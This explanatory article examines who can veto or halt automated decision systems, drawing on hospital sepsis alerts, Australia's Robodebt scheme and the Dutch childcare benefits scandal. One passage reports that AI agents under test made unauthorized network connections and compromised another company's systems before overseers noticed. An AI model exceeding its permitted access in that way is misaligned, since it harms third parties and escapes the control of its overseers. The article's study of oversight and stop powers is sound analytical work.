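# Who Inside an Organization Can Veto an Automated Decision System

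## What does it mean to have the power to stop an automated decision system?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about people or influences the person who makes it. Some systems apply a few fixed rules, such as a formula that compares a benefit claimant's declared income with tax records. Others use machine learning to derive rules from past cases. Welfare agencies use these systems to look for overpayments, and hospitals use them to flag patients who may be getting worse. The organizations that run them usually employ someone who could notice that one is going wrong, often an engineer or analyst, sometimes a lawyer or the clerk who handles the cases. That person's power to act on the problem varies widely, and "stopping" a system can mean several different things.

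Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, described a typical situation in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* in early 2026. An elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's software flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The hospital's protocol required giving her intravenous fluids at once after such a flag. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

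That probably protected the patient (the account is Hart's, and the hospital would not comment on the case). But neither the refusal nor the dopamine changed the alert. The next dialysis patient with low blood pressure could set it off again, perhaps with a less experienced nurse and no physician in earshot.

### Advice, overrides, gates, vetoes and rollbacks

Hart's refusal was an *override*, in which a worker departs from the system's output in a single case while the system stays in use. His refusal held because a physician backed it, so he barely had that power himself. Some hospitals' rules require a physician's backing. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong about a patient with leukemia, but she needed a physician's approval to override it, according to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review.

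*Advice* is an objection or warning that the decision-maker is free to ignore. Beebe also tried this in 2023, when her hospital introduced BioButton, a chest-worn sensor that tracks patients' vital signs and alerts nurses to changes. Before the rollout, Beebe, who was also a union representative, used a right in the union's contract to request a formal discussion with management. The nurses wanted to know how the device would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to an alert. Managers had few clear answers, she told Scientific American, and the rollout went ahead. Advice can carry far more weight than this and still leave the decision-maker free to ignore it, as when government lawyers doubted the legality of Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme.

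A *release gate* is an approval required before anyone may launch or expand a system. If Hart's hospital had required a kidney specialist's signature before the sepsis alert went live in the emergency department, the specialist could have kept the alert out until someone addressed how it handled dialysis patients. American hospitals share no such gate for AI tools and often have to validate them on their own, whereas new drugs have a gatekeeper. AI companies usually set out the gate in a *safety framework*, their published rules on which tests a model must pass, which safeguards it needs, and who decides.

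An *internal veto* is the power of someone inside an organization to prevent or halt the use of a system, so that it stays stopped unless a named superior reverses the decision. For example, a head of nursing would hold a veto if they could switch off the sepsis alert on every ward and only the chief executive could switch it back on. A pause that any project manager can undo doesn't count. The holder doesn't need the final word, which almost nobody in a hierarchy has, but whoever overrules them must be a particular person acting under their own name. Someone who controls a release gate holds this kind of veto until launch, and needs a separate power to halt the system after that.

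*Rollback* means withdrawing a system, or a version of it, after launch. It can follow a veto, a court order, or advice that an executive eventually took, and it is often hard to tell which. UC Davis dropped BioButton after a pilot of about a year. Beebe says the hospital found that nurses were catching trouble in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. The hospital says the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitors. Both attribute the decision to the device's performance, and neither gives the nurses' early objections as the reason.

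### Who can see what

The people around a system see different parts of it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate the correction of single outputs in real time from "systemic" oversight, which looks at many outputs together and can change the system itself. A radiologist who fixes an error in one AI-generated report is doing the former. A designer who notices that a model's accuracy has drifted, and retrains it, is doing the latter. They add a compliance layer, where for example a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining. In practice many more jobs than these touch a system:

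| Role | Can usually see | Often cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, nurses, call screeners | The person affected, and the single output that makes no sense | Whether the error is a fluke or happens every day |
| Engineers and data analysts | Error rates, bad input data, what the code actually does | What a wrong output does to somebody's life, or whether the rule is lawful |
| Lawyers | Whether the law allows the decision and the method behind it | How the software applies that method |
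| Data protection officers | Which personal data the system uses, and on what legal basis | Harm that involves no misuse of data |
| Risk officers | Complaints, losses and incidents across departments | Faults that nobody has logged |
| Executives | Costs, deadlines, political or commercial stakes | Whatever their subordinates leave out |
| Boards | The executives' account, and the auditors' | Daily operation |
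| Vendors | The design, and the same product at other customers | Local practice, and they have a sale to protect |

The people with authority over the whole system are mostly toward the bottom of this table, while those with first-hand knowledge of its faults are mostly toward the top. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) points out that the employees who have to use a system generally did not decide to introduce it, and that its introduction often shifts power to outside developers who know less about the daily work. When the job is split among managers, developers, testers, evaluators and caseworkers, it can become unclear who is responsible for a given decision, which the paper calls a "responsibility vacuum".

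VerA is a prototype questionnaire that an organization fills in when it introduces an automated decision system. One of its questions, which is worth asking in any organization, is who may halt the use of the system entirely. The default answer is "nobody". VerA then flags anyone who is responsible for an area but has no authority to change anything in it. The pandemic ended plans for case studies in real workplaces, so there is no evidence yet on how organizations would fare with it.

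### Information, authority, independence and time

A switch is of little use to someone who may not touch it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, distinguish technical control, meaning that it is possible to monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control, meaning that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. The institutional half yields the four conditions that a person needs before a power to stop can work:

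- *Information*: they know that the system is going wrong, and roughly how.
- *Authority*: their decision binds other people.
- *Independence*: they can say no without putting their job or pay at risk, and the people they would stop don't control them.
- *Time*: they learn of the problem, and can act on it, while a stop would still change the outcome.

Some evidence suggests that the institutional authority to stop a system is missing more often than the technical means. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models from rival companies classify incidents of AI harm from a public database. Of the 1,213 incidents he kept, 972 involved no stop of any kind. In 340 of those, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had provided for one. In 506 of these 632, the technical means existed but legal or institutional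 authority was missing.

These numbers are rough. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent of incidents. Perez counted deepfakes and similar content as gaps in the law, but acknowledges that another reader might call many of them technical. For physical harms and autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, the pattern reverses and the gap is usually technical. Perez also includes the powers of courts and regulators, so 506 is not the number of employees who lacked a veto.

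A person needs all four conditions to be able to stop a system. Someone who sees a problem but has no authority can only give advice, and a person in charge who lacks information ends up approving whatever arrives. Even people who meet every other condition can run out of time. At OpenAI, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, engineers noticed some unauthorized network traffic from AI agents under test in May 2026, but nobody grasped its wider significance until an audit in July. By then, the agents had compromised parts of another company's systems.

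Independence is the easiest of the four to overlook, because someone can lack it and still hold the formal powers. NaviHealth, a company that manages nursing-home care for American health insurers, uses an algorithm called nH Predict, which predicts a patient's discharge date by comparing the patient with a database of six million others. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, it predicted 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer cut off payment, although she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge found in her favor more than a year later, after she had spent her life savings. The health news outlet STAT reported her case in a series that The Pulitzer Prizes reprinted as *Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT*.

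NaviHealth called the prediction a guide, which implies that staff could depart from it. But the company set its case managers a target of keeping stays within 3 percent of the predicted length, and later within 1 percent, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). On a stay of 16.6 days, 1 percent is four hours. When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. Staff who strayed from the predictions risked dismissal, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*. UnitedHealth, which owns NaviHealth, told Healthcare Dive that it does not use nH Predict to decide coverage. If STAT's reporting is right, these employees had the information and nominal authority to override the prediction, but the target gave that authority almost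 no practical value.

Losing one condition may also weaken another. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw an automated system in a task that involved a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about the situation than those who had one. This doesn't show that they knew less, but it fits the plausible idea that people who can't act on warning signs gradually stop looking for them.

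The four conditions above may not be enough. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on philosophy, psychology and law to propose a different set of four: causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is close to authority, but the paper defines it strictly. A stop button that doesn't work is a "pseudo-option", as is any intervention that the workplace disregards by default. Fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, have no counterpart in the list above.

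The four conditions make a stop possible, but somebody still has to think of it as their job. Perez describes an accident that suggests this gap matters. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. A couple of them pulled at him briefly and moved on. There was a marked stop button nearby that anyone could press, and none of the riders had a boss to fear. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later. Since some riders tried to help, indifference can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps it didn't occur to them that the button was theirs to press.

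### A named person and a stop that works

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the effective capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. Their definition also holds those people accountable for failing to use that capacity. The ability to warn, audit or publish a report is not enough. They wrote with the most advanced AI developers in mind, but they also ask who inside hospitals, banks and ministries can say no.

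They accept an answer only if it has four parts. It must name a person with defined authority, not a committee or a job title. It must give the date the arrangement took effect. It must include a number that an outsider can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. Because they call a stop authority that nobody has ever used or tested "a claim, not a fact", the answer must also identify a stop that someone has used, or has tested under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened.

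*Who Can Say No?* offers an argument and a proposal, but it does not compare organizations with and without a named stop-holder. It states that none of the theories it draws on establishes that its proposed measures will work. Three of its four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review. The paper's test can show whether a stop power is real, but whether real stop powers prevent harm is a separate empirical question.

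Even with the test, it is hard to judge a power that goes unused. Suppose a risk officer at a bank has held a veto over its credit-scoring models for five years and has never refused one. The veto may work so well that she never needs it, because the modelling teams know what she would reject and repair or drop weak models before she sees them. Or she may have no real power, because she sees only a two-page summary or because everyone knows the chief executive would quickly overrule her. An outsider would see zero refusals in either case. A higher number would not settle the question either, since frequent stops can mean a vigilant supervisor or shoddy work by the modelling teams. Public records of AI incidents don't help much because, as Perez notes, a stop that averts the harm is less likely to enter them.

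Other evidence can separate the two cases. If teams withdrew or changed models after the risk officer asked questions, the veto had an effect, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues treat decisions changed after a challenge as stronger evidence than the number of stops. A drill also helps, just as pulling the stop cord in a factory shows whether the line halts. So does finding out what happened to the last person who objected. Sometimes a dated copy of the objection survives with a list of recipients, so an outsider can trace who read it and what they did next.

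## Why did internal legal advice not stop Robodebt?

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme under which the Australian government, from 2015 to 2019, used software to claim back supposed overpayments from current and former welfare recipients. The calculation broke the law. Government lawyers warned of this in late 2014, before Cabinet had seen the proposal, but the scheme still ran for more than four years. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in July 2023. Greggery (2023), the inquiry's senior barrister, recalls in *Justice for Robodebt* that it gathered more than 900,000 documents and called over 100 witnesses. This evidence, along with the unusual number of dated copies of the objections that survive, makes it possible to trace how the warning passed from one official to another.

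### How averaging turned honest claims into debts

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers gave the tax office a total for the year or for a period of employment. Robodebt's software divided that total evenly among the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had declared at the time.

A person might earn 26,000 Australian dollars in 13 fortnights of work and claim benefit in the other 13 fortnights of the year, when she earns nothing. Her employer reports the total as income for the full year.

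| | Each of 13 fortnights in work | Each of 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What averaging assigns | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Income she seems to have hidden while on benefit | None, as she claimed nothing | $1,000 |

Averaging income over the year gives the right answer for someone on the same wage all year, but many people on these benefits had uneven earnings. If a recipient's income averaged 1,000 dollars a fortnight, the department would recalculate her benefit as if she had earned that amount every fortnight and demand the difference. In this example, she seems to have concealed 13,000 dollars, even though every declaration she made was true. The errors don't cancel out, because averaging understates her income only in fortnights when she claimed no benefit.

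Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence of steady pay. Under Robodebt, a letter told recipients to explain the discrepancy themselves, sometimes for work done five years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the averaged figure stood. The government then took the money from their current benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

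The Senate committee report *Accountability and justice* (2022) estimated that the scheme raised 1.73 billion dollars in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and that the government pursued some 381,000 of them for almost 752 million. The government later cancelled the debts and promised to repay what it had collected. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the 2020 class action settlement at 1.2 billion dollars, including 112 million in compensation. More than half of the recipients got less than 300 dollars of that compensation, and one in four got less than 50. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) says the government had budgeted for savings of 4.77 billion dollars, but the scheme saved about 406 million and cost 971 million.

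### Who could have refused

Two departments shared the welfare portfolio. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which came up with the scheme, paid benefits and recovered debts, mostly through its agency Centrelink. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for policy and administered the Social Security Act. DHS couldn't easily bypass DSS, because the proposal had to reach Cabinet in the Minister for Social Services' budget submission.

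The idea came from DHS's compliance branch, whose managers were under pressure to review more cases. In a minute of June 2014 they wrote that "legislation itself is not a barrier", and cited a section of the Act that allows averaging only in specific circumstances. The officials responsible were not lawyers and had misread the section. In October they described the plan to DSS at informal meetings with no agenda or minutes. DSS reacted negatively and asked its own lawyers for advice. Simon Jordan wrote, with the approval of a more senior lawyer, Anne Pulford, that a debt based on averaging over a year "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

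The phrase "may not" was cautious, but DSS officials understood it as an objection to the method. The legal magazine LSJ reports that there is no evidence DSS sent the opinion to DHS at the time. DHS had its own evidence against the method. According to the Attorney-General's Department, a 2014 DHS analysis compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and found that just over 95 percent differed.

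Jordan and Pulford had given advice, but the scheme could proceed without their signature. The people who could refuse it were more senior: the secretary of each department (its most senior public servant), the two ministers, and the Expenditure Review Committee, the part of Cabinet that approves budget measures. Parliament could also have refused if the scheme needed a change in the law. The change would have had to pass the Senate, where the government relied on the votes of small parties and independents and already had many bills waiting, as Greggery points out. So the lawyers' view on whether the scheme needed legislation also determined whether the Senate would vote on it. This probably gave DHS a strong incentive to find a different answer.

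### How the warning dropped out of the Cabinet proposal

On December 30, 2014, DHS's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, met the new Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, who wanted options for recovering more welfare overpayments. DHS drafted a brief and showed it to DSS. On January 16, a DSS official, Whitecross, emailed his deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, strongly advising against the averaging plan. She later agreed that the legal advice he described "was unequivocal". Four days later, DSS sent DHS a list of its objections. Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager in charge, passed the list to his staff with the words "DO NOT FORWARD". At the inquiry, he and the two officials who drafted a reply accepted that it had not sensibly answered the legal point.

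DHS changed the brief's wording instead. By January 23 Withnell had removed "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning", along with any mention of new legislation. DSS pushed back, and the version Morrison signed on February 20 did tell him that the law would have to change, but it was hard to see why because the brief no longer made the averaging obvious. He authorized DHS to develop the proposal in consultation with DSS, so DHS didn't need DSS's approval.

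By February 26 DHS had drafted a budget proposal stating that no legislation was necessary. Greggery notes that nobody from either department could clearly explain the reversal. The text that went to Cabinet included a promise of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". DSS officials received a draft in early March, and almost nobody questioned it. The committee approved the measure on March 25, one of 51 from that portfolio.

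DSS may have stopped objecting because Wilson thought its objection had succeeded. The Royal Commission accepted her evidence that she did not know DHS still intended to average income. But the promised savings were a clue that it did, since DHS could not achieve them without averaging. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission concluded that Wilson refrained from asking too closely how the scheme would work because DHS was resisting DSS's advice and the minister wanted the scheme to go ahead.

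### What the corruption investigation found

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), a federal body that began work in July 2023. The NACC's report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled DSS officers while the departments were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that in 2017 Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies.

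The finding about Withnell best explains why the 2014 advice failed. The Royal Commission had concluded that he set out to mislead Cabinet. The anti-corruption investigators found an earlier deception, directed at the officials best placed to compare the proposal with the law. Those officials needed to know what the scheme would do in order to object to it, so a correct legal opinion in their files was of little use once they had false information about the scheme.

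The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct: Campbell, Morrison, the DSS official Catherine Halbert, and DHS's chief counsel, Annette Musolino. The Royal Commission had criticized all of them severely. It found, for example, that Campbell knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent, and that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask an obvious question. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* reports that the anti-corruption body blamed the departments for Morrison's failure to realize that their advice was misleading. The two inquiries also addressed different questions, because "corrupt conduct" is defined in law and an official can do the job badly without meeting that definition.

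Critics had attacked the corruption inquiry before it started. In April 2024 the anti-corruption body decided not to act on the referrals. After complaints, the Inspector who oversees the body found that its Commissioner had engaged in "officer misconduct" by mishandling a conflict of interest with one of the six people referred. An outside reviewer then reopened the matter. The investigators heard all their witnesses in private, over 35 days. They referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal court, and made no new recommendations. NBR's *New report puts 'Robodebt' scandal to bed, but smell lingers* complained that the report took no action and questioned the body's effectiveness. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, welcomed the corruption findings but wanted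 stronger regulation of automated decisions in government.

### The pause of 2017 and the second legal opinion

In late 2016 DHS expanded and further automated the scheme, and the media widely reported complaints about false debts. In January 2017 the department paused its online system to fix problems recipients were having with it. It also suspended averaging from February to August for people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished their review, then resumed it.

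The pause shows that DHS had the technical means and the authority to interrupt the software, even with savings already in the budget. But DHS used the pause to repair the system. Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, added a manual step before staff could average someone's income, but he would not reconsider averaging itself because he believed Cabinet's decision bound him. The Royal Commission accepted that he believed this, but thought he could still have investigated the problem and taken it to a more senior minister.

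On January 6, while Campbell was on leave, DHS's acting secretary asked for advice on whether averaging was lawful, which the department had never obtained. Mark Gladman, a DHS lawyer, urged the department to consult the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal practice. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that he told the inquiry that the more he looked at his department's arguments, the less they seemed to match what it was doing. Another lawyer concluded that the legislation did not permit averaging and sent that opinion to Musolino on January 23.

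The Royal Commission found that Campbell, back from leave, told officials to stop working on the request because she was worried that the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful. It also found that Musolino never put the warning to the executives in writing because she knew they didn't want to hear it. The anti-corruption body later cleared both women of corrupt conduct. Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, assigns much of the responsibility for the illegality to the heads of the legal divisions, who did not pass on their staff's doubts, and to the senior leaders above them. That seems fair for DHS in 2017, where junior lawyers could not stop the scheme themselves and their warnings had to go through a chief counsel who worked for the people running it.

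DSS went back to Pulford, who had approved the 2014 opinion. This time she advised that averaged tax data could justify raising a debt if DHS used it as a last resort. The Royal Commission found this wrong in law and thought she most likely knew it. It concluded that a DSS colleague had pressured her to supply a legal justification for what DHS was already doing. Pulford had the same expertise as before and knew at least as much about averaging, but she had lost her independence, which is one of the four conditions for a working stop power.

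The original legal warning had led to a second opinion that made the scheme harder to stop. The Ombudsman had opened an investigation and asked DSS for its legal advice on averaging. The Royal Commission found that Wilson decided to withhold the 2014 opinion. A week later DSS sent both opinions, falsely explaining that DHS had adjusted the scheme in response to DSS's concerns. In April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme complied with the law, relying heavily on an assurance from DSS's secretary, Finn Pratt, who had not checked. The Attorney-General's Department notes that both departments later cited that report to defend the scheme.

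Some people who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal won. On March 8, 2017, one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, decided that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. A DHS lawyer reviewed the decision and found no legal error or grounds for appeal. DHS recalculated that one debt but kept using averaged data for everyone else's, so the decision overrode one result without stopping the system. Other recipients were unlikely to find out about the decision because the tribunal did not publish decisions of this kind.

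### What the staff who ran it said

Compliance staff could see the problem without legal training. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that in 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director in DHS's compliance branch, had reservations about putting the proposal forward without testing it with policy experts, lawyers or outsiders. Her director, Jason Ryman, shared her reservations but felt there was no time. He later removed the reference to averaging from the Cabinet proposal, by his account on a superior's instructions.

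A pilot in mid-2015 involved 2,600 recipients. About 60 percent did not respond when DHS tried to contact them, far more than the budget process had assumed. This mattered because DHS averaged the income of recipients who did not respond. Staff drafted a brief for Campbell, but according to a November 2015 email, Withnell had decided it would not go to her. The Royal Commission couldn't establish whether she had heard the results in person or whether her staff were afraid to give her bad news. Karen Harfield, who took over customer compliance in 2016, realized by about September of that year that DHS was averaging the income of more people than it had intended, according to The New Daily's *Top staff ‘resistant’ to Robodebt overhaul* (2022).

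Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, saw that the new process could not collect the information needed to work out a debt properly. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, then her assistant director and director. On January 25, 2017, Campbell emailed all staff to assure them that nothing had changed in the way DHS assessed income. Taylor replied that the message was misleading. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns. The Canberra Times reports that Taylor retired that July, having warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people. The public service union also sent open letters and formal correspondence to ministers and executives, but got little meaningful response.

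The staff objections in these accounts came mainly from people in compliance, policy and law. The closest thing to a technical warning was the 2014 comparison of averaged and manual debts, which found a mismatch of 95 percent but did not delay the budget proposal. Better ways for staff to report problems would not have been enough in Taylor's case. Her email reached Campbell, the head of the department, but Taylor could not require her to act on it, or even to give reasons for carrying on.

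An Australian Public Service Commission taskforce later found that almost all the officials it investigated had failed to challenge the scheme as concerns emerged, and that too few people who received assurances had checked them. SBS News reports that twelve public servants had breached the code of conduct and that the taskforce named only two of them, Campbell and her successor at DHS, Renée Leon.

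### A draft that nobody finished

Leon took over DHS in September 2017. She had played no part in designing the scheme, and she had the authority to halt it. By her account, she asked Musolino more than once in 2018 whether the scheme was lawful. Musolino said it was, because a decision-maker may rely on the best evidence available. The answer reassured Leon, but the Royal Commission found that Musolino had no reasonable basis for being so confident.

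At DSS, assistant director Kristin Lumley had doubted the scheme's legality since early 2017, but her superiors refused her request to get outside legal advice. By mid-2018 a more senior official, Allyson Essex, also had doubts and approved getting outside advice. The law firm Clayton Utz sent its draft on August 14, 2018. The advice was described as potentially "catastrophic" for the scheme, according to InDaily Queensland's *If legal advice isn’t what the government wants to hear* (2022). The firm offered to "rework subtly" its advice but warned that there was little room to do so. DSS paid the bill and never asked for a final version.

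Lumley prompted a colleague to raise the advice with Essex in September, compiled a folder with a chronology of every legal opinion on the scheme, and followed up by email in December. The Canberra Times reports that Essex told the inquiry she had informed a deputy secretary, who replied "it's legal". He denied it, and the Royal Commission believed him. The commission suggested that Essex may have dithered because the advice would be so awkward for Campbell, who by then was secretary of DSS. More than a year after the draft arrived, the government was still raising unlawful debts on a huge scale.

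The legal unit at DSS let the officials who had requested an opinion decide what to do with it, which seems to have been normal practice across the public service. Those officials could leave an unwelcome opinion in draft indefinitely, without having to reject it or explain themselves. The Royal Commission criticized the habit of leaving advice in draft and called the in-house lawyers' approach "remarkably passive", according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*.

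### The Solicitor-General and the court case

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a former university student with a Robodebt, asked the Federal Court to rule that averaging was unlawful. DHS recalculated her debt and reduced it to zero, which allowed the government to argue that the court had nothing left to decide. On March 27 the Australian Government Solicitor sent DHS a draft opinion that Masterton had good prospects on averaging. It recommended more senior advice, possibly from the Solicitor-General, the government's top legal adviser, but DHS took five months to prepare the request.

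In an opinion received on September 24, the Solicitor-General clearly advised that the scheme was unlawful. Leon did not tell Stuart Robert, the responsible minister, until October 29, and DSS received a copy nine days after that. By Leon's account, Robert answered, "Legal advice is just advice." He couldn't recall the conversation, and the Royal Commission thought his memory was at fault but attached no importance to the remark. Even so, the remark accurately describes how lawyers' opinions on the scheme had been treated since 2014.

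On November 8 Robert told Leon to stop using averaged tax data, and on November 19 Robert announced that the government would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. The scheme closed in June 2020.

Legal advice finally worked in 2019, most likely because the alternative was to lose in open court. The Solicitor-General reached the same opinion as Jordan and Pulford. He was much more senior, which must have helped, but the litigation made a bigger difference. A second applicant, Deanna Amato, had sued in June 2019, and as Greggery explains, the facts of her case did not let DHS recalculate her debt to zero. In October an outside barrister advised that the government had no properly arguable defense. Given how DSS had treated the Clayton Utz draft, it might never have asked for the Solicitor-General's opinion without the two lawsuits.

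### Would the Royal Commission's remedies have held in 2015?

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed new rules for budget proposals and for in-house lawyers, as well as a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government accepted all but one of the commission's 57 recommendations, some only in principle.

Recommendation 15.1 would require every new budget proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law to be carried out lawfully. The 2015 paperwork already included the question "Is legislation required?", but this could be read as asking only about legislation to authorize the spending. Recommendation 15.4 adds that the standard wording must make clear what the legal advice is, which risks it covers and who gave it. Under these rules, an answer that was vague in 2015 would have been plainly false, which might have deterred some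 officials but would not have stopped someone who was prepared to mislead colleagues.

Recommendation 15.2 would have done more, because it requires any legal advice on whether a proposal needs legislation, internal or external, to accompany the proposal when it goes to other agencies and Cabinet ministers. In March 2015 this would have put the DSS opinion in front of the Expenditure Review Committee. The Royal Commission thought somebody might then have asked what had changed since the lawyers wrote it, and the departments would have struggled to answer. But DHS had already removed averaging from the text, so an official could still have claimed that the advice concerned an earlier version of the plan and left it out. DSS told the Ombudsman much the same story in 2017, and the Ombudsman accepted its assurances.

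Under Recommendation 15.3, the proposal must also state whether the Australian Government Solicitor has reviewed the advice and agrees with it. Neither review nor agreement is compulsory, so a proposal could comply by stating that no review had happened. But a review in 2015 would probably have supported DSS's lawyers, given what the office wrote about Masterton's case four years later.

The recommendations on lawyers would have made little difference in 2015. Recommendation 19.1 puts the Australian Government Solicitor on the panel that selects each department's chief counsel, 19.2 and 19.4 require training in professional independence, and 19.3 gives DSS written practice standards. But DSS's lawyers had got the law right in 2014 without these measures, and DHS didn't ask for legal advice on averaging until January 2017. The measures might have helped Pulford and Musolino resist pressure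 that year, though a chief counsel chosen by a better panel would still have worked for the secretary.

Under Recommendations 19.5 and 19.6, a department must either finalize a draft legal opinion within three months or record its decision not to, with reasons. DSS would have had to do one or the other with the Clayton Utz advice by mid-November 2018, a year before averaging ended. The rule would not have forced anyone to stop raising debts, but it would have been uncomfortable to write down a reason for abandoning an opinion that might end the scheme, and the next inquiry would have had that document.

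The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since implemented the budget recommendations and those on dealing with the Ombudsman, and that these should be enough to prevent the kind of corrupt conduct it found. They make that conduct harder to hide, but none of the ten recommendations on budget proposals and lawyers lets a lawyer hold back a proposal, and ministers may still proceed after reading a negative opinion. A release gate in 2015 would have needed a stronger rule, such as one barring the Expenditure Review Committee from considering the scheme until the Australian Government Solicitor had certified it as lawful. DHS would then have had to drop averaging, take a bill to the Senate, or deceive a second set of lawyers who did not answer to its secretary.

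## What happened to the 2017 warning inside the Dutch benefits agency?

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their childcare benefit, in some cases tens of thousands of euros. In March 2017 an in-house adviser, Sandra Palmen, told her managers that the agency had acted unlawfully in one group of about 300 cases and should compensate the parents. Her memo reached the whole management team within a day, whereas the Australian lawyers' opinion on averaging never got to some of the people who needed it. The Dutch agency still spent years fighting the parents in court.

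Palmen's memo was about a fraud investigation that officials ran. The 300 cases came from that investigation, although popular accounts often blame an algorithm. The agency did use a machine-learning model to choose applications for checking. Only people at the top could have both stopped the model and acted on the memo.

### How parents lost benefits they had already received

Childcare benefit pays part of the cost of formal childcare for about 583,000 households. The agency responsible, Toeslagen ("Benefits"), was at the time a directorate of the tax administration, which belongs to the finance ministry. Toeslagen pays before it checks. Parents apply for care that has just taken place or is still to come, and the agency pays an advance within eight weeks and usually recovers any overpayment long afterwards. This reliance on trust makes the system vulnerable to abuse, according to *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen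 De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the July 2020 investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

Parents also have to pay a share of the cost. Until October 2019 the agency took an "all or nothing" view of the law, so a parent who had left part of that share unpaid could lose the benefit for the entire year. Someone who had received 9,000 euros and was 150 euros short on her share might have to return all 9,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, often sided with the agency. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry committee, held legislators and judges responsible along with the tax administration.

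Group investigations made this harsher. Around 2013, a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with some cash. Politicians demanded action, and in September 2013 the tax administration set up a team called CAF to investigate "facilitators", intermediaries such as tax advisers or childminding agencies that it suspected of organizing fraud. The team investigated the intermediary, and Toeslagen then decided what to do about the intermediary's clients.

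In the case known as CAF 11 or "Hawaï", the intermediary was a childminding agency, and the suspicions came from reports by the municipal health service. Toeslagen stopped benefits for the childminding agency's clients in 2014 and examined the families' entitlement afterwards. Officials called it a "soft stop" when they cut off payments before the deadline for sending in documents, and a "hard stop" when they cancelled the benefit retroactively and reclaimed what they had paid.

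### How the risk model chose applications

The finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) described the model to parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Toeslagen staff built it in 2013 for childcare and housing benefit, using thousands of applications that colleagues had already found correct or incorrect. The software identified characteristics that separated the two groups, such as income, benefit debts, or the distance between home and childminder, and gave more weight to those that separated them best. Every month it scored new applications and changes to existing ones from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 percent fell below 0.2. Staff then checked by hand as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for, without seeing the score or the reason for the selection.

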